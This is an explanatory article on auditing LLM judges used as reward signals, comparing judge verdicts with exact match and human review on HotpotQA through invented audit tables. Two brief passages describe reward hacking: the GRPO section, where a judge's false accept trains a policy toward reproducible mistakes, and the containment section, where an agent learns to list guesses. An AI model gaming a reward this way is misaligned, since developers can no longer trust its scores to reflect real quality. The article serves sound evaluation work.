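# Using an LLM judge as a reward signal and measuring its errors against exact match on question-answering benchmarks

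## What a judge reward is and what it is checked against

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It receives a question and an answer, sometimes with further material, and returns a grade, such as accept or reject, or a number on a scale. The grade becomes a reward signal when developers use it to train the system that produced the answer or to choose between versions of that system. Judges cost less than human graders and can grade free-form answers. They also make mistakes, so a system's grades may improve more than its answers do, or improve when its answers haven't.

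Measuring the judge's mistakes requires a second score for the same answers, called the oracle score, which the people running the check treat as true. Question-answering benchmarks are convenient for this because each question comes with a reference answer. The simplest oracle is exact match (EM), which is 1 if an answer equals the reference after the text is normalized by fixed rules, and 0 otherwise. An audit is a sample of answers that have both a judge score and an oracle score.

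### HotpotQA and its two metrics

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 112,779 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers read a paragraph from each of two articles and wrote a question that required both. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The Mother Love Bone article identifies him as Andrew Wood, and an article about another album gives the one-word reference answer, his earlier band Malfunkshun. Most reference answers are about this short. In a sample of 100, 30 were people, 13 were groups or organisations, 10 were places, 9 were dates and 6 were yes or no.

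The benchmark's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, normalises both the answer and the reference in four steps: it lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. Exact match is then a test of whether the two strings are identical. The script also computes token F1, a measure of word overlap that, like exact match, HotpotQA took over from an earlier benchmark, *SQuAD* (2016). Let *p* be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and *r* the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). Here are three invented answers to the Malfunkshun question:

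| Answer | After normalisation | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Malfunkshun. | malfunkshun | 1 | 1.00 |
| The band was Malfunkshun | band was malfunkshun | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mother Love Bone | mother love bone | 0 | 0.00 |

In the second row, one word in three matches, so *p* is 1/3 and *r* is 1. The answer is right, but exact match scores it 0, which is one of several kinds of error exact match makes. F1 reduces this error but can also give credit to wrong answers. If the reference were "Fort Richardson, California", the wrong answer "Fort Ross, California" would get an F1 of 0.67. For yes/no questions, the script prevents such partial credit by setting F1 to 0 when either string is just "yes" or "no" and the two differ.

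### Judges with and without the reference answer

A reference-based judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and judges whether the candidate agrees with the reference. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) is typical. It tells the model to accept a candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference, given the question, to use no outside knowledge, and to end with a fixed phrase that a program can read.

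A reference-free judge grades an answer without a reference answer, using the question, what the model learned in training, and perhaps the documents that the agent retrieved. This is much harder than comparing two short strings. For example, deciding whether Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun without a reference is close to answering the question again.

Judges given a reference answer do not always follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped the reference answers in four question sets for wrong ones, then asked thirteen judge models to grade candidates that matched either the old reference or the new. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of cases correctly with the original references and 49.8% after random swaps. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. Accuracy dropped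 most when the candidate matched a false reference and judges rejected it anyway. The swaps were artificial, and some of the random ones were absurd, but a real answer key can also conflict with what a judge knows if it goes out of date. For example, one HotpotQA question is about which team a basketball player plays for. In its supporting text, from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, Buddy Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings, a team he has since left.

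Where an answer key exists, the main reason to use a judge is that a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the case of a reference that reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model that answers "the FBI". String matching marks this answer wrong, but a judge will normally accept it. F1 similarly penalizes correct answers for being long. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports a test on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations, in which only the answering prompt changed. Average F1 ranged from 18.7% to 52.9%, and the paper attributes the entire difference to verbosity. It predicts a smaller effect on HotpotQA, whose references are short names and dates, but uses a judge there too.

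A compromise is to check for an exact match first and use the judge only on the misses, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does for search questions. The judge can then add credit but never remove it, so in any later audit the combined score will be at least as high as the exact-match score.

Unlike benchmark questions, the questions that users put to a deployed assistant come without reference answers, and a request for a plan or a summary has many acceptable responses. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) discuss judges that look for safety violations and for breaches of a required response format. These tasks also lack an answer key, so the only ground truth is a set of labels that someone has to pay for.

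### Why test a judge where it is not needed

A reference-free judge has almost no use for grading HotpotQA answers, since the benchmark already has an answer key, but that key makes the benchmark useful for testing the judge. The tester withholds the key from the judge, collects its grades, and then checks them against the key. The key is kept out of the prompt because a model's error rates when it can see a reference answer are weak evidence of how it will do in deployment without one.

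Applying a judge's benchmark results to its intended use requires an assumption, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) states precisely. A function fitted to predict the oracle score from the judge's score gives an unbiased average for a new system if and only if its residuals (oracle score minus predicted score) average zero on that system's answers. Individual errors therefore don't bias the average as long as they cancel out on the new answers, as they did on the benchmark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a related condition, called judge invariance, for reusing a judge's measured error rates on a different model.

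The assumption is weaker for a new kind of question than for a new model. HotpotQA answers are brief and factual, and answers in deployment may be neither. The benchmark has also been public since 2018 and draws on Wikipedia, so a modern judge has probably seen many of its facts in training, but it will not have seen the facts in a company's internal documents. Both differences suggest that a reference-free judge will be more accurate on HotpotQA than in deployment. A bad result on HotpotQA is therefore more informative than a good one. If a judge accepts a fifth of the wrong answers to Wikipedia trivia, there is little reason to trust it on harder questions.

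### Three uses of the same mark

In the simplest use of an LLM judge, an evaluator averages the judge's marks over a benchmark and publishes the result as an accuracy or a similar measure. Only the average matters here, so false accepts and false rejects can offset each other.

A search can use the judge's score to choose among candidates. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry in a biomedical question-answering challenge, replaced majority voting with a judge that compares all the candidate answers to a question and picks one or, in some configurations, merges several. It gives the judge reference answers only when they are available. An evolutionary search keeps or discards whole agents, prompts or programs, using their average score as the measure of fitness. A judge's error can decide the outcome if it favours a particular candidate, but it doesn't change the ranking if it affects every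 candidate equally.

The third use is reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm adjusts a model (the policy) so that answers with high reward become more likely. When an answer key exists, developers often compute the reward from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveR*, trained an agent on HotpotQA and Natural Questions with exact match as the outcome reward. Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, used the sum of F1 and exact match. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and otherwise the F1 score, if it is at least 0.3. Under this rule, "Fort Ross, California" would receive 0.67. A judge's score can replace these key-based rewards. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), which trains an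 agent to answer questions about code repositories, has a judge score completeness from 1 to 100 and converts the result into a few discrete levels to keep noise out of the training signal.

A single error by the judge can affect training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model answers the same question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*). Suppose the model gives four answers and all are wrong. A perfect judge gives each a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the judge accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each, so training pushes the model towards the accepted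 mistake. When the mistake has a feature that the model can learn to reproduce, the result is reward hacking.

### False accepts, false rejects and J

Four counts summarize an audit of a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 answers to HotpotQA questions, 600 of which the oracle marks as correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
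| Correct answers | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| All answers | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, 80/400 or 20%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 30/600 or 5%. Some papers use the medical-testing terms specificity and sensitivity, which are one minus these rates, respectively. The false-accept rate differs from the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, 80/650 or about 12%, which changes whenever the agent gets better or worse even if the judge's behaviour does not. The judge gap is the judge's mean score minus the oracle's on the same answers, here 65% minus 60%, or 5 points.

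The Youden index, *J*, is 1 minus the two error rates, which gives 0.75 in this example. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1 and a coin-flipper has 0; a negative value means that the judge would do better with its verdicts reversed. Collot and colleagues show why this number matters for comparing systems. If a share *x* of an agent's answers is correct, the judge accepts

accepted share = (1 − false-reject rate) × *x* + false-accept rate × (1 − *x*) = false-accept rate + *J* × *x*.

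With the invented counts, the judge's acceptance rate is 0.20 + 0.75*x*, where *x* is the true accuracy, so a true improvement of 10 points shows up as 7.5. A small judge gap is also poor evidence of a good judge. At a true accuracy of 80%, this judge would accept 80% of answers, a gap of zero, while still passing one wrong answer in five. These results assume that the error is class-conditional, meaning that it depends only on whether an answer is correct and not on its wording, its question or which agent wrote it.

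When one class is rare, the rate of agreement with the oracle can favor the worse judge. In one comparison by Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of the labelled responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge agreed with the labels more often, 90% of the time against 85%, because nearly all the responses were harmless and it cleared more of them. But its *J* was lower, 0.49 against 0.61, so it would have shrunk real differences between models more.

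### Two things called calibration

A judge's numerical score can be the probability that an answer is right. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. But many judge scores are not probabilities. *ScalableRAG* (2026) uses a judge that may give fractional credit between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.8 is a grade under a rubric rather than an 80% chance that the answer is right. The paper calls the average a "judge score" to distinguish it from accuracy.

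A perfectly calibrated judge may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a judge that gave 0.6 to every one of the 1,000 invented answers above would be perfectly calibrated, since 60% of them are correct. Luo and colleagues also distinguish confidence that matches the chance of being right from confidence that ranks right answers above wrong ones.

"Calibration" has a second sense in the literature on judge error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "calibration dataset" for a set of answers with human labels, from which it estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity to adjust an average. "Correction" is the clearer name for this operation, because it works on accept/reject marks that carry no probability and produces a single number for the whole set of answers. In the invented audit, correction lowers the judge's average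 mark from 65% to 60%, but the 80 wrong answers that the judge accepted keep their mark of 1.

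## Deciding whether exact match is a good enough ground truth

When an audit uses exact match as the ground truth, some of the false accepts it records are exact match's mistakes. One HotpotQA question asks which band formed first, Loudspeakers or Marcy Playground. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that answered "Marcy Playground was formed first." Exact match gives this answer 0 because the reference is only the band's name. A judge that accepts the answer is right, but the audit records a false accept. If this happens often, the audit overstates the judge's false-accept rate, and a correction based on it moves the average score towards an exact-match score that is itself too low.

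### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Exact match most often rejects correct answers because their wording differs from the reference. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected 493 answers that people judged correct and exact match rejected. Half of them (50.3%) meant the same as a reference answer. Some used another form of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", and others added or dropped a word, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". In 10.1% of the 493, the reference appeared word for word inside a longer explanation, as in the Marcy Playground answer.

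A containment test, which accepts any answer that includes the reference, would accept those longer explanations, but it can still fail on yes/no questions. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) gives an example from HotpotQA, which asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The reference is "yes". Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered that both were American and of the same nationality, but never used the word "yes".

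Exact match can reject a correct date or number because it is written differently from the reference. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "September 8, 2010", which doesn't match a reference of "8 September 2010", and *PoTRE* (2026) lists an answer of 7/5 where the key has 1.4. The HotpotQA script's normalisation causes other errors. It deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "right-back" becomes "rightback" and doesn't match "right back". It also turns 1.4 into 14, so exact match would accept an answer of 14 when the reference is 1.4.

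Some correct answers are more or less precise than the reference. They make up 15.0% of the cases that Kamalloo and colleagues collected. For example, "1960" and "July 4, 1960" both correctly say when the United States flag gained its 50th star. These cases need more judgement than aliases do, since a more specific answer can be wrong in its details. *PoTRE* counts "Aspergillosis" as correct where the key has "Fungal infection", but that answer is right only if the patient in the question has that particular infection.

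The answer key may be incomplete or wrong. List-style questions, where the key often names only some of the acceptable answers, made up 20.6% of the 493 cases. One such question asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its key leaves out the Postal Service. Another 14% of the cases came from ambiguous questions and incorrect keys, such as a key that gives K'iche' rather than Mestizos as Mexico's largest ethnic group.

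HotpotQA has such problems too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave random subsets of fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer disagreed with the answer key. In the three reading-comprehension sets, HotpotQA, SQuAD2.0 and DROP, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions. Most of these questions were too open-ended for anyone to easily list every acceptable answer.

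### Two human-judged studies from 2023

Two studies measured how much these errors matter for systems that answer questions without a supporting passage. Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from twelve systems. Two annotators judged each answer with the help of a search engine, and a third settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

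Every system scored higher with the human labels than with exact match, but the increase varied widely. Given only the question, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, rose from 12.6% to 71.4%. With 64 example questions and answers in its prompt, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, the highest score of the twelve systems. The ten other systems, most of them trained to produce short answers, gained between 13 and 22 points. Exact match rejected about 82% of the correct answers from InstructGPT without examples, but only about 22% of those from DPR, an older system that copies its answer from a retrieved passage.

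This difference matters more than the low scores because exact match would still rank the systems properly if it rejected the same share of every system's correct answers. Instead, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. InstructGPT, judging with the reference answers, reached 0.75, although it made mistakes and overrated the long answers it had written itself.

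Wang and colleagues had people judge five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the larger set behind NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They also scored the answers automatically, using exact match for DPR+FiD, a retrieval system and the only one that gave short answers, and containment for the four chat models. On Natural Questions, the automatic scores were lower than the human ones by 9.7 points for DPR+FiD and by 14 to 17 points for the chat models. As a result, DPR+FiD ranked ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on the automatic scores (59.2% against 57.9%) but behind it on the human ones (68.9% against 73.0%). On TriviaQA, the automatic scores were about 8 points lower for every system, and the ranking stayed the same.

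Neither study fully checks the answer key. Kamalloo and colleagues expanded the key with answers that people accepted, which recovers correct answers but still counts a wrong answer as correct if it matched a faulty reference. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time but kept some factually wrong references and judged answers against them. The systems in both studies are also long out of date. The finding that exact match penalises an answering style still applies, and a newer model may have that style too.

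### A ranking that exact match reversed on HotpotQA

The October 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues shows this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two models from the same family with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both ran in the same harness, the program that manages a model's prompts and tools. The harness retrieves Wikipedia passages, has the model write a follow-up query, retrieves again, and has the model answer from summaries of the results. Each model attempted 300 HotpotQA questions 128 times.

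The larger model, Qwen3-32B, had the lower average success rate by exact match. Kim and colleagues found this counterintuitive and switched to a score that requires the answer to contain the reference and an LLM judge to confirm it is correct. Qwen3-32B came out ahead on this score. They print five of its answers that exact match rejected, and all five state the reference inside a sentence, for example "The player is a right-back for Liverpool."

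The new score is stricter than a judge alone because an answer that leaves out the reference gets no credit. This stops the judge from accepting a completely different name by mistake, but it also rejects correct aliases and rewritten dates. Kim and colleagues don't report human labels for these answers, so the claim that the second ranking is the true one rests on the examples and on the expectation that the larger model is better.

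Results from other models make that claim more plausible. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) re-scored eight models on four reading-comprehension sets, including 1,124 HotpotQA questions. They left out yes/no questions and gave each model the passages it needed. They gave their judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, the reference answer and had it grade only the answers that exact match had rejected. The table gives some of the HotpotQA scores.

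| Model | Exact match | Exact match, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4% | 91.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.8% | 75.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% | 92.8% |

In the Qwen and Mistral families, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one by exact match, but lower once the judge reviewed the answers that exact match had marked wrong. A Llama judge also reversed both rankings, so the result doesn't depend on a Qwen judge grading Qwen models. This happened even though the prompt told the models to put their final answer between tags, so asking for a separate answer field isn't enough to make exact match reliable.

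To check the judge, Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions, dropped 39 because the answer key was wrong, and labelled eight models' answers to the other 161. The judge's verdicts correlated with the human labels at 0.85, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched the key exactly, yet the model scored between 34% and 61% by exact match on the four full sets. A random sample would almost certainly have included some matches, so this one seems to contain mostly cases where exact match fails.

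*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a more moderate estimate. Three graduate researchers labelled three models' answers to HotpotQA questions, and their majority vote set the final label. Agreement with these labels was measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Depending on the model, kappa was 0.49 to 0.60 for exact match, 0.66 to 0.76 for F1, and 0.76 to 0.90 for a GPT-4 judge that saw the reference answer. Exact match is useful on HotpotQA, but its errors can be as large as the judge errors an audit is meant to measure.

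### Sending the disagreements to people

The usual repair is to have people decide the cases where the judge and exact match disagree. This costs much less than labelling everything. Suppose, in an invented audit of 500 HotpotQA answers, that the two scores produce these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match accepts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Exact match rejects | 60 | 240 | 300 |
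| All answers | 250 | 250 | 500 |

Reviewers read the 70 disagreements. They find that 36 of the 60 answers that only the judge accepted are correct, and that the 10 answers that only exact match accepted are correct too. If exact match made no other error, 236 answers are correct. The invented audit now gives a different picture of the judge:

| | Against exact match | After review |
|---|---|---|
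| True accuracy | 200/500 = 40% | 236/500 = 47.2% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge gap | 10 points | 2.8 points |
| False-accept rate | 60/300 = 20% | 24/264 = 9.1% |
| False-reject rate | 10/200 = 5% | 10/236 = 4.2% |
| Youden index | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Most of the 10-point gap that appeared to be the judge's error came from exact match. Someone who trusted the first column would have lowered the judge's score from 50% to 40%, which is further from the true score than 50% was.

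The review should be blind, because reviewers may defer to the judge if they know it accepted an answer. If they see only disputed answers, they may also guess why they are reading them. It helps to mix in answers on which the two scores agree, shuffle the order, and hide the agent's name. Badshah and colleagues hid the model names and randomised the order.

It is harder to decide whether to show reviewers the reference. Badshah and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both showed it, which makes reviewing faster. But a wrong reference can then lead the reviewer to the same wrong verdict that exact match gives. Kamalloo and colleagues showed only the question and the answer, without revealing whether the answer came from a model or from the key. For HotpotQA, reviewers can read the two supporting Wikipedia passages and judge the answer before they see the reference.

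Reviewers also need a rule for partly correct answers. One question in Ho and colleagues' data was which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. The reference is "actor", and a model answered with a list of five jobs that included actor. The human annotator rejected the answer, but the judge accepted it. The correlation between the judge and the human labels was 0.35 on questions about jobs, compared with 0.90 on questions about numbers. Many of these disputes depend on how generous the marking should be, so reviewers should have a written rule before they start, and it should match the judge's prompt.

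In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the judges and the labels followed different rules. The judges looked for any error in an answer relative to the source documents, while the automatic labels recorded only whether the answer had adopted one particular false claim. Reviewers read 25 answers that a judge had flagged and the labels had cleared. In 22 of them the judge had found some other real error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. The reviewers confirmed no false alarms, but a sample of 25 can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 12% among such answers. A HotpotQA audit can have the same mismatch if the judge is prompted to reject unsupported side remarks and the oracle checks only the short answer.

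### Errors that the judge and exact match share

Reviewing only the disagreements leaves 430 of the 500 invented answers unread, and two scores can agree and both be wrong. If the key is out of date, an outdated answer matches it, and a judge with equally old knowledge will accept that answer. Exact match also rejects a correct answer that is missing from the key, and a judge that relies on the same key may reject it too. When Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT the references and used it as a judge, it accepted 344 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, but it did hardly better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong keys.

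Reviewing only the answers on which the judge and exact match disagree also favours the judge. Each time reviewers overturn exact match, a disagreement becomes an agreement. They can't turn an agreement into a disagreement, because they don't review the answers on which the two scores agree. The judge's measured agreement can therefore rise but not fall, however many errors the two scores share.

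Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. In discrepancy analysis, they retest only the patients for whom the two tests disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* treats discrepancy analysis as an example of verification bias, which arises when the truth is known only for a small and possibly unrepresentative group.

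The remedy is to also review a random sample of the answers on which the two scores agree. Suppose the reviewers in the invented audit read 60 of the 240 answers that both scores rejected and find 3 correct. That rate of 5% suggests about 12 correct answers among the 240. The estimated true accuracy rises from 47.2% to 49.6%, and the false-reject rate more than doubles, from 4.2% to 22/248, or 8.9%. The false-accept rate changes little, from 9.1% to 9.5%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only three correct answers, and a larger sample would make them more precise. The 190 answers that both scores accepted also need to be sampled, since each wrong answer among them is another false accept.

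Errors are much rarer among agreements than among disagreements, but agreements can still contain many errors because there are more of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious questions in seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Inspection found that 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. At those rates, a benchmark with 27 unflagged questions for each flagged one would have equally many bad questions in each group. Vendrow and colleagues call their own error counts a lower bound because their method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key.

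### Choosing the ground truth

Exact match is a good enough ground truth if its own errors are small compared with the judge's. Before using it, the tester can read a random sample of perhaps 50 answers that it rejects and count how many are correct. In the invented audit, exact match's known errors came to 7.2 points and the judge's remaining gap was 2.8, so exact match was too inaccurate to measure the judge's errors.

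| Ground truth | Accepts an answer if | Errors that remain | Suffices when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it equals the reference after normalisation | rejects aliases and full sentences | the agent gives bare answers and a sample of its rejected answers contains few correct ones |
| Alias match | it equals any form on a list, or fits a written pattern | rejects forms that nobody listed | most answers are names, dates or numbers with predictable variants |
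| Containment | it includes the reference | rejects aliases; accepts denials and lists of guesses | the agent writes sentences and isn't trained on this score |
| Human-reviewed labels | a blind reviewer judges it correct | reviewers' mistakes; ambiguous questions | the audit will estimate or correct the judge's error rates |

Exact match can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for comparing two agents if it rejects about the same share of each agent's correct answers. Two versions of an agent that share an output format may meet this condition, but two different models often won't, as the Qwen results show. An agent that improves under a search may not meet it either because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a better harness can gain points just by reformatting answers that were already correct. They selected their own harnesses by exact match, but their main findings held when they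 repeated the whole optimisation with the containment-and-judge score.

Alias match is easy for dates and numbers because a program can convert them to a standard form before comparing. Kamalloo and colleagues tested an answer key made of patterns on CuratedTREC, a set of 444 questions from a 2002 competition. The pattern-based scores averaged 9.9 points below the human scores, but the ranking of systems was the same under both, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. HotpotQA gives only one reference answer per question, so someone has to collect the aliases for names.

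Containment works best on distinctive names, but it can still accept bad answers. If the reference is "Malfunkshun", it would accept "The band was not Malfunkshun but Mother Love Bone", or a list of ten bands that included Malfunkshun. An agent rewarded for containment can learn to write such lists. Short references also match by accident unless the program compares whole words, since "no" occurs in "not" and "northern". Adding a second model helps with these cases. Balamurali and Cheng combined containment with a small model that checks whether the answer implies the reference, and this agreed with human labels about as often as a GPT-4o judge did. But a score that relies on a judge, including the score in Kim and colleagues' paper, cannot serve as the ground truth for auditing that judge, because it repeats some of the judge's errors.

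The safest ground truth for estimating a judge's error rates is exact match corrected by human review of the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Answers that reviewers accept can be added to the answer key as aliases, so they don't need to be reviewed again in the next audit. If the agent's answering style changes, it will still produce forms that no reviewer has seen, and the new disagreements will need review.

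## Running the audit on HotpotQA

Once the testers have chosen an oracle, they finalize the judge, collect answers from the agent, have the judge mark them, and compare its marks with the oracle's. The steps are simple, but their order matters because the audit will probably make the judge look better than it is if people can still change the judge or the sample after seeing some of the results.

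### Fixing the judge and drawing the sample

Before the judge marks any answers, the testers should freeze its exact model version, prompt and sampling settings, and the program that reads its verdicts, since changing any of these can change the error rates. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without renaming it, so a dated version is safer where one exists. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran their judge at temperature zero in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* At this setting, a model always chooses its most likely next word, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

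Developers usually improve a judge's prompt by reading its mistakes, and for this they need answers that aren't in the audit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares tuning a judge on the audit's own answers to p-hacking. Even rewording the prompt after looking at a few disagreements fits the judge to those answers, so its measured error will be lower than its real error. The testers can avoid this by splitting the questions before anyone looks at the results. They might take 700 HotpotQA questions, use 200 to write the prompt, and hold out 500 for the audit. If the audit leads them to change the prompt again, they need new questions for the next audit.

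The answers should come from the agent that the judge will later score. The false-accept rate is an average over the wrong answers in the sample, and these differ between agents. If asked for Andrew Wood's earlier band, a weak agent may reply with a year, which almost any judge would reject. A stronger agent is more likely to say Mother Love Bone, a band he did belong to. Auditing the weak agent's answers would therefore understate how often the judge accepts the stronger agent's mistakes.

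The testers should also choose the questions at random, since hand-picked ones may be easier or harder than the rest. When testers want to compare two agents on the same questions, Arawjo advises labeling both agents' answers to every question in the sample.

### What the judge may see

A reference-free judge must not see the reference answer, but it could also learn the answer from the supporting sentences that HotpotQA marks for each question. Li and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 91.3% of the questions correctly when given only those sentences, and 44.5% when given long collections of Wikipedia articles that contained them. A GPT5-mini judge that saw the reference answers graded the responses. A judge that receives the marked sentences therefore has most of what it needs to work out the answer. The judge should see the passages that the agent retrieved if it will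 also see them when its scores are used. Otherwise, it should see no passages.

The judge should also read the agent's answer in the same form as it will during search or training. That may be the agent's whole reply, whereas exact match needs a short string, so a program often extracts the final answer before scoring it. Some disagreements will then arise only because the two scores are based on different texts. The testers should store both texts so that they can recognise these cases later.

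The prompt should also leave out the agent's name and the exact-match score. Pagadala and colleagues included the benchmark's answer and its accepted aliases in their judges' prompt, but left out which model wrote the response and under which experimental condition.

### Answers and verdicts that a program cannot read

An audit depends on one program to extract the agent's final answer and another to extract the judge's verdict, and either can fail. Pagadala and colleagues describe a failure of the first kind, from a synthetic test of whether a wrong hint makes a small model less accurate. Their scorer marked 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. The drop came from the scorer, because every response it marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested. When they deleted the marker and reran the scorer, it marked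 all 800 responses correct.

The marker appeared more often in one condition than in the other, so it looked like an effect of the hint. The same thing could happen in a HotpotQA audit if two agents format their answers differently. In the same paper's search experiments, the scorer failed to read 23 answers from Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, because the model put its answer line in bold.

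The judge's verdict can also be unreadable, for example when it runs out of tokens or replies that an answer is "partly correct". The testers should record this as a third outcome and keep the raw reply, because dropping such cases can hide real errors. Suppose that a judge rejects 10 of 200 correct answers, a false-reject rate of 5%, and that 4 of those 10 rejections are unreadable replies that the training program treats as rejections. Dropping those four would lower the rate to 6/196, or 3.1%. But the agent would still have received no reward for those four correct answers, so 5% is the right figure for the reward as a whole. The 3.1% shows how much fixing the verdict format would improve the reward.

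### What the four counts show

In the invented audit of 500 HotpotQA answers, the judge and exact match both accepted 190 answers and both rejected 240. The judge alone accepted 60, and exact match alone accepted 10. With exact match as the oracle, these four counts give every standard measure for an accept/reject judge:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gap | 250/500 − 200/500 | +10 points | 6.8 to 13.2 points |
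| Agreement | (190 + 240)/500 | 86% | 82.7% to 88.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| False-accept rate | 60/300 | 20% | 15.9% to 24.9% |
| False-reject rate | 10/200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Youden index (*J*) | 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

The 0.50 in the kappa row is the agreement expected by chance. The judge accepts 50% of the answers and exact match accepts 40%. If their marks were unrelated, both would accept 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the answers and both would reject 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus 0.50, divided by the remaining 0.50.

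The judge gap measures only the error in the judge's average, because false accepts and false rejects offset each other. Here the false accepts raise the average by 12 points and the false rejects lower it by 2. A judge with 160 false accepts and 110 false rejects would have the same 10-point gap, but its *J* would be −0.08, slightly worse than a coin flip.

Agreement and kappa both depend on how often the agent is right. If the judge keeps its error rates of 20% and 5% but the agent answers only 10% of questions correctly, agreement falls to 82% and kappa to 0.42. If the agent is right 95% of the time, agreement rises to 94% while kappa falls to 0.55. *J* stays at 0.75 throughout, so neither agreement nor kappa is a good way to compare judges that marked different agents. Neither measure shows the direction of the errors, either. If the judge alone accepted 10 answers and exact match alone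 accepted 60, agreement and kappa would be the same, but the judge would be too strict rather than too lenient.

High agreement is especially poor evidence that a judge can compare two systems. Arawjo simulated judges with various scoring biases and ran ordinary significance tests on pairs of equally good systems. Such tests should find a false difference 5% of the time. With accept/reject marks, a judge whose kappa against human labels was 0.81 could still produce false differences about 37% of the time. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a range many researchers would call almost perfect.

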